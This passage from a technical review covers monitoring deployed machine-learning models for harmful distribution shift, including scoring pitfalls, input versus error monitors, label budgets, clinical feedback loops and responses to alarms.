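Later work has largely accepted the criticism. The survey *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) judges most of the popular data sets unsuitable. In one of them, a single anomaly of about 35,000 time steps makes up around 65% of the anomalous steps, so a detector can find most of the anomalous steps while missing every other anomaly.

Scoring rules have caused as much trouble as the data. Under a common convention called point adjustment, a detector that flags any reading within an anomaly is credited with detecting every reading in it. Suppose a series of 20,000 readings contains one anomaly 1,000 readings long. A detector that ignores the data and flags 1% of readings at random will almost certainly hit the anomaly, and it will raise about 190 false alarms elsewhere. Its F1 score after point adjustment is still about 0.91.

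*PaAno* (2026) introduces a neural detector and evaluates it without point adjustment on TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark that corrects inconsistent labels and has more realistic anomalies. In TSB-AD's own comparison, simple architectures and statistical methods often did better than elaborate neural networks. This supports Wu and Keogh's doubts about deep learning, but it does not show which simple method suits monitoring of model inputs, because the benchmark tests for anomalies, many of them brief, rather than lasting changes in the inputs.

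*PaAno* also reports four measures of how well a detector ranks anomalous readings above normal ones. These do not depend on the choice of a single threshold, but they combine results from many thresholds, most of which would produce far too many false alarms for live use. Two detectors with the same overall score can therefore have very different detection delays at an ARL of 1,000.

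## What an input alarm says about model performance

A detector with a short delay and few false alarms can still raise alarms for input changes that don't affect the model's error rate. That rate depends on how often each kind of input arrives and how often the model is wrong on that kind. Suppose a lender's model is wrong about 5% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, and a tenth of applicants are self-employed. Its error rate is 6.5%. If the self-employed share rises to 40%, the error rate rises to 11%. If only the mix of salaried occupations changes, and the model is equally accurate on each, the error rate stays at 6.5%, but an input monitor may still raise an alarm. If a recession makes more salaried applicants default, the error rate can rise even though the inputs look the same as before.

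### Harmless shifts and invisible harm

In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, Cao (2026) fitted an income model to Californian census data and applied it elsewhere. The average inputs in Washington, D.C., and South Dakota differ from California's by similar amounts. The model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington, D.C., and 27.8% in South Dakota.

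Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested monitors on two chest X-ray classifiers that turn each image into 1,024 numbers, which a final layer combines into the outputs. They shifted these numbers only in directions that left the outputs unchanged. A monitor of the principal components raised an alarm in all six tests, and a monitor of the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves, with blur, noise and other distortions, the component monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

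In the study by Badea and colleagues, the best monitor for predicting harm depended on how they measured harm. The change in the average predicted probability was the best guide to errors in the probabilities, and a distance between principal components was the best guide to how well the classifier ranked patients. Neither classifier met the study's minimum standard of accuracy, so the results are more useful for illustrating this distinction than for ranking the monitors.

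Using more data can make an input monitor raise more alarms on harmless changes. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) set three monitors to a 5% false-alarm rate on reference data and tested them on harmful and harmless changes in radio conditions. The input monitor raised an alarm in 38% of the harmful windows and 31% of the harmless ones. A monitor that estimated the model's error raised an alarm in 82% of the harmful windows and 9% of the harmless ones. Averaging over five windows improved the error monitor's rates to 96% and 8%, but increased the input monitor's alarm rate on harmless changes to 53%. Accumulating evidence makes a detector more sensitive to changes in whatever it measures, whether or not they affect the model's performance.

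Input monitors can also miss serious harm, because concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged. If a hospital changes how it gives anti-nausea drugs, patients with the same records may become less likely to vomit after surgery, and a risk model's predictions will be too high. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) both describe this limit on monitoring without labels. Monitoring embeddings or a classifier's confidence has the same limit, because the model computes both from the inputs.

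Stable measured performance does not prove that a shift is harmless either. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their drift detector raised an alarm after some delay, while the classifier's average AUC over 14 conditions hardly changed. But that average doesn't measure how the classifier handles a disease outside those 14 conditions, and Kore and colleagues warn that the classifier may label a new disease as normal.

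### Tests for changes above a relevant size

With enough data, a monitor can detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%, which nobody would retrain a model to fix. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, therefore tests whether a model's quality has moved by more than a tolerance Δ. The monitor raises an alarm when

|μ̂(t) − ĝ| > Δ + margin

where μ̂(t) is a smoothed estimate of quality at time t and ĝ is the baseline. The margin allows for noise, autocorrelation and repeated testing over the whole monitoring period.

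The theory assumes that quality changes smoothly, that the noise is stationary and its dependence over time fades quickly, and that the operator fixes the length of the monitoring period in advance. Under these assumptions, as measurements become more frequent, the chance of any false alarm is at most the chosen level, and the chance of missing a deviation larger than Δ tends to zero. The smoothing window is centred on t, so a live monitor has to wait for later readings or accept a less accurate estimate.

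In simulations where quality stayed constant and no change was tolerated, a t-test uncorrected for repetition raised a false alarm in about 80% of runs, while Heinrichs's main test and CUSUM did so in fewer than 5%. His test also worked when quality fell abruptly, which violates its smoothness assumption. He recommends CUSUM when any change matters and his own test when the operator can tolerate small changes. In a second set of experiments, on simple classifiers, a t-test corrected for repetition performed about as well.

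Even a lasting shift well below CUSUM's reference value k makes alarms much more frequent, as does a small error in the baseline, so k is not a tolerance. An operator who wants to tolerate a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation can set k midway between that shift and a target shift of one standard deviation, then raise the threshold until the one-sided average run length is back to 931 with the tolerated shift present. By the usual approximation, detecting the target shift then takes about 16 readings instead of 10.

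Choosing Δ is easier for accuracy than for an input, because no general rule converts a shift in a feature into lost accuracy. Heinrichs also monitored confidence as a substitute for accuracy, with similar results. But in the experiment where accuracy fell, the two classes had moved closer together, which put more inputs near the boundary between them and lowered confidence too. If only the correct answers had changed, confidence would have stayed the same.

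### Estimating errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors from its inputs. Predicting the exact size of each error is hard, so the method only tries to separate large errors from small ones:

1. On labelled data, choose a level above which an error counts as large and a cut-off above which a predicted error flags the input. Of the pairs for which fewer than 20% of the flagged inputs have small errors, use the one that catches the largest share of large errors.
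2. On live data, track the share of inputs that the second model flags.
3. Subtract the share flagged by mistake in the labelled data and a margin for chance. Raise an alarm if the result exceeds the normal share of large errors by more than a chosen tolerance.

The method caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as mistaken flags are no more common than in the labelled data. A harmless influx of inputs that the second model wrongly flags as difficult would break this assumption. If the correct answers change but the inputs do not, the flagged share stays the same, so the test does not detect the harm.

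Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on about 7,300 artificial shifts in four datasets. The second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, yet the method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable because a shift counted as harmful if the same detector would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so the two versions were scored against different sets of 2,971 and 1,218 harmful shifts.

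Natural shifts were harder to detect. When Amoukou and colleagues trained income models on one US state and applied them to others, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm from such a monitor is strong evidence of harm, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model is fine, because the monitor can miss many harmful shifts.

Other methods estimate harm differently. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models and proves that this detects deterioration under certain assumptions about the shift. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors the model's running error rate with the help of predicted labels and limits the probability of a false alarm.

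### Spending a limited labelling budget

If an expert can supply correct answers on request, the operator can use the inputs to decide when to request them. In Cao's design, a shift in the inputs triggers labelling, but only the labels can raise the alarm. The monitor uses the bet described earlier for readings between fixed limits. Each reading is now 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and τ, the highest acceptable error rate, replaces the normal mean. As long as the error rate stays at or below τ, changes in the inputs cannot make the bet profitable on average.

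The alternative is to decide when to buy labels from earlier labels alone. A monitor that labels every hundredth input may have to wait 99 inputs after a change before it sees any evidence. Cao proves that no rule of this kind can avoid such a wait. If b is the share of inputs labelled in normal operation, the worst-case delay is at least roughly

(log A)/h + 1/b

where A sets the false-alarm level and h is the average evidence in each label after the change. The result describes the limit in which A grows and b shrinks together. With b = 0.2%, the second term adds 500 inputs. For a simple model in which harm comes with a fixed shift in normally distributed inputs, an input trigger removes that term.

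Cao tested the designs on two census tasks, predicting income and travel time. When harmful shifts also changed the inputs, the input trigger raised an alarm after about 840 to 2,230 inputs. The best of three label-history rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long, and the gap was widest at the smallest budgets.

The order reversed when Cao kept the inputs the same and changed which predictions were wrong. The table gives the average delay, measured in inputs, with the number of runs out of 500 that raised no alarm in brackets. The average counts each of those runs as a delay of 200,000 inputs.

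| Task | Share labelled in normal operation | Label history only | Input trigger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1% | 4,906 (0) | 136,060 (153) | 9,614 (0) |
| Income | 0.2% | 18,957 (0) | 193,622 (458) | 41,934 (4) |
| Travel time | 1% | 11,052 (0) | 191,466 (411) | 18,634 (0) |
| Travel time | 0.2% | 42,502 (2) | 200,000 (500) | 70,236 (49) |

The combined design splits the budget between the two rules. It was nearly as fast as the input trigger on shifts that changed the inputs, and far better than that trigger on shifts that left the inputs unchanged, so it is the safer choice for an operator who does not know which kind of shift to expect.

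Harmless shifts can use up the label budget, because the limit applies only to normal data. After the harmless move to Washington, the input trigger requested labels for more than 99.7% of inputs. At that rate, a service with 10,000 inputs a day and a 1% budget would go from 100 labels a day to almost 10,000. An operator would need a hard cap, which would lengthen the delay. Cao's design also assumes that labels are available immediately, which is possible when a radiologist rereads a scan but not when a lender has to wait for defaults.

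### What clinical monitoring should test

In a position paper, Dolin and colleagues ask hospitals to test separately for changes in the data and losses in performance. The performance test raises an alarm only if the loss exceeds a margin that clinicians consider meaningful. A second version of this test checks whether performance has fallen below a fixed minimum, regardless of how well the model performed at the start.

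Dolin and colleagues also want tests that can find harm in small groups of patients. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% among a tenth of patients, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points. They propose testing whether the joint distribution of patient characteristics and correct predictions has changed, then searching for the worst-affected group and collecting labels for those patients.

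In Dolin and colleagues' workflow, a significant change in the data leads to a performance test. A hospital that tested only the inputs at the first stage would never reach the performance test if the relation between inputs and outcomes changed but the inputs did not. Dolin and colleagues include a test for that change, but it needs labels, and they list the shortage of labels as an open problem. Their framework assumes that patients within each period are independent, and it does not cover generative models.

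### When predictions change the outcomes

Even complete and timely outcome data can give a misleading picture of model performance if clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to return to hospital within 30 days, and 40 of them would do so without extra care. If follow-up appointments prevent half of those readmissions, only 20 patients return. The share of correct flags then appears to be 20%, although it would have been 40% without the appointments.

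Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated this readmission problem. A CUSUM that ignored the effect of treatment detected changes fastest in some scenarios and was among the slowest in others. They compared it with six designs that allowed for treatment, combining three definitions of failure with either ordinary clinical data or randomised follow-up. Under the most sensitive definition, failure meant overconfident risk predictions in any patient group, rather than a fall in the share of correct predictions. Randomisation sped up detection when outcomes changed among patients with follow-up, but slowed detection when outcomes changed among patients without follow-up, because it left fewer patients in that group.

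*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows when a hospital can monitor an algorithm using data from untreated patients alone. The hospital has to compare outcomes among patients with similar predicted risks, instead of calculating one overall error rate. This works if, at a given predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment, or if any bias from that decision stays constant over time.

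In one version of their CUSUM, each untreated patient contributes

(y − p)z

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, p is its expected probability, and z is a list of quantities such as the predicted risk. The monitor adds these contributions from every possible starting point, takes the largest total, and compares it with a limit from simulated outcomes. Detection was generally slower when clinicians trusted the model more, because fewer high-risk patients went untreated. At the highest level of trust, a competing CUSUM that reweighted patients by their chance of treatment never detected the change, even though it knew the true chances.

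The researchers also applied their CUSUM to a model of nausea and vomiting after surgery, with monitoring starting in December 2019. The CUSUM raised an alarm in late 2020. Possible causes included new practices for anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients and the effects of COVID-19 on patients' health, but the alarm could not show which was responsible.

A model's measured performance can even be good because its use causes harm. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival, doctors withhold an artificial lung because the chance is below 10%, and the patient dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a fall in a model's ability to separate high-risk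 from low-risk patients may be a sign that its use is helping.

### From alarm to response

Checks that need no labels take the least work, so they come first. An engineer can look for missing values, changed units, failed database joins and software updates near the estimated change point. The next step is to find which features or components moved, and whether the change affects all inputs or only one site, language or customer group.

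If the data are genuine, a random sample of labelled inputs from after the change can show whether the model has become worse. If its normal error rate is 10%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 250 labels for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, and about 1,500 for a rise to 12%. Extra labels from the affected group help to detect worse performance in that group, but the analyst has to weight them correctly when estimating the overall error rate.

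Kore and colleagues recommend using a drift alarm to trigger this check when labels are slow or expensive to get. If a hospital already measures performance on a regular labelled sample, they suggest checking whether that sample still represents the hospital's patients. Their detector needed large samples. With 500 X-rays it could not detect even the largest simulated rise in the share of men, and with 4,000 it needed a rise of 40% to detect a change.

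| What the investigation finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A fault in the data pipeline | Repair it, keep the old baseline and exclude the faulty data |
| A genuine, lasting change with errors within tolerance | Keep the model and set a new baseline for the inputs |
| More errors, with reliable recent labels | Recalibrate or retrain, test the new model, then set a new baseline |
| More errors, without enough reliable labels | Restrict the model's use or return decisions to people while collecting labels |

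When several problems occur together, Leest and colleagues propose estimating how much performance each repair would recover, so engineers can start with the most valuable one. Frequent retraining is not always worthwhile. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model never retrained averaged an AUC of 0.875 over six years. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893, and retraining every three months raised it to 0.892.

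### The danger of a new baseline

Resetting the baseline silences the alarm even if nobody has fixed the problem. If a faulty data feed caused the alarm, repairing the feed later will look like a new shift.

Repeated resets can also hide a large change. If an operator resets the baseline after each of six successive rises of half a standard deviation, the stream ends up three standard deviations from the original reference data. As with principal components, keeping the original baseline alongside the new one reveals the total movement. Performance tests that measure losses from the latest baseline have the same problem, which is a reason to keep a fixed minimum performance level as well. Thresholds calibrated on natural variation also give no guarantee against an adversary who adapts the inputs to avoid an alarm.

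Retraining can build bad data into the model. In the intensive-care example, the deaths of patients who were denied the artificial lung enter the next training set, and the retrained model predicts even lower survival for similar patients. When a model works well, retraining can cause the opposite error. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that if clinicians prevent the outcomes a model predicts, retraining on the results may remove the signals that made it useful. Before using recent outcomes for retraining or a new baseline, the operator therefore needs a record of which patients clinicians treated because of a prediction.
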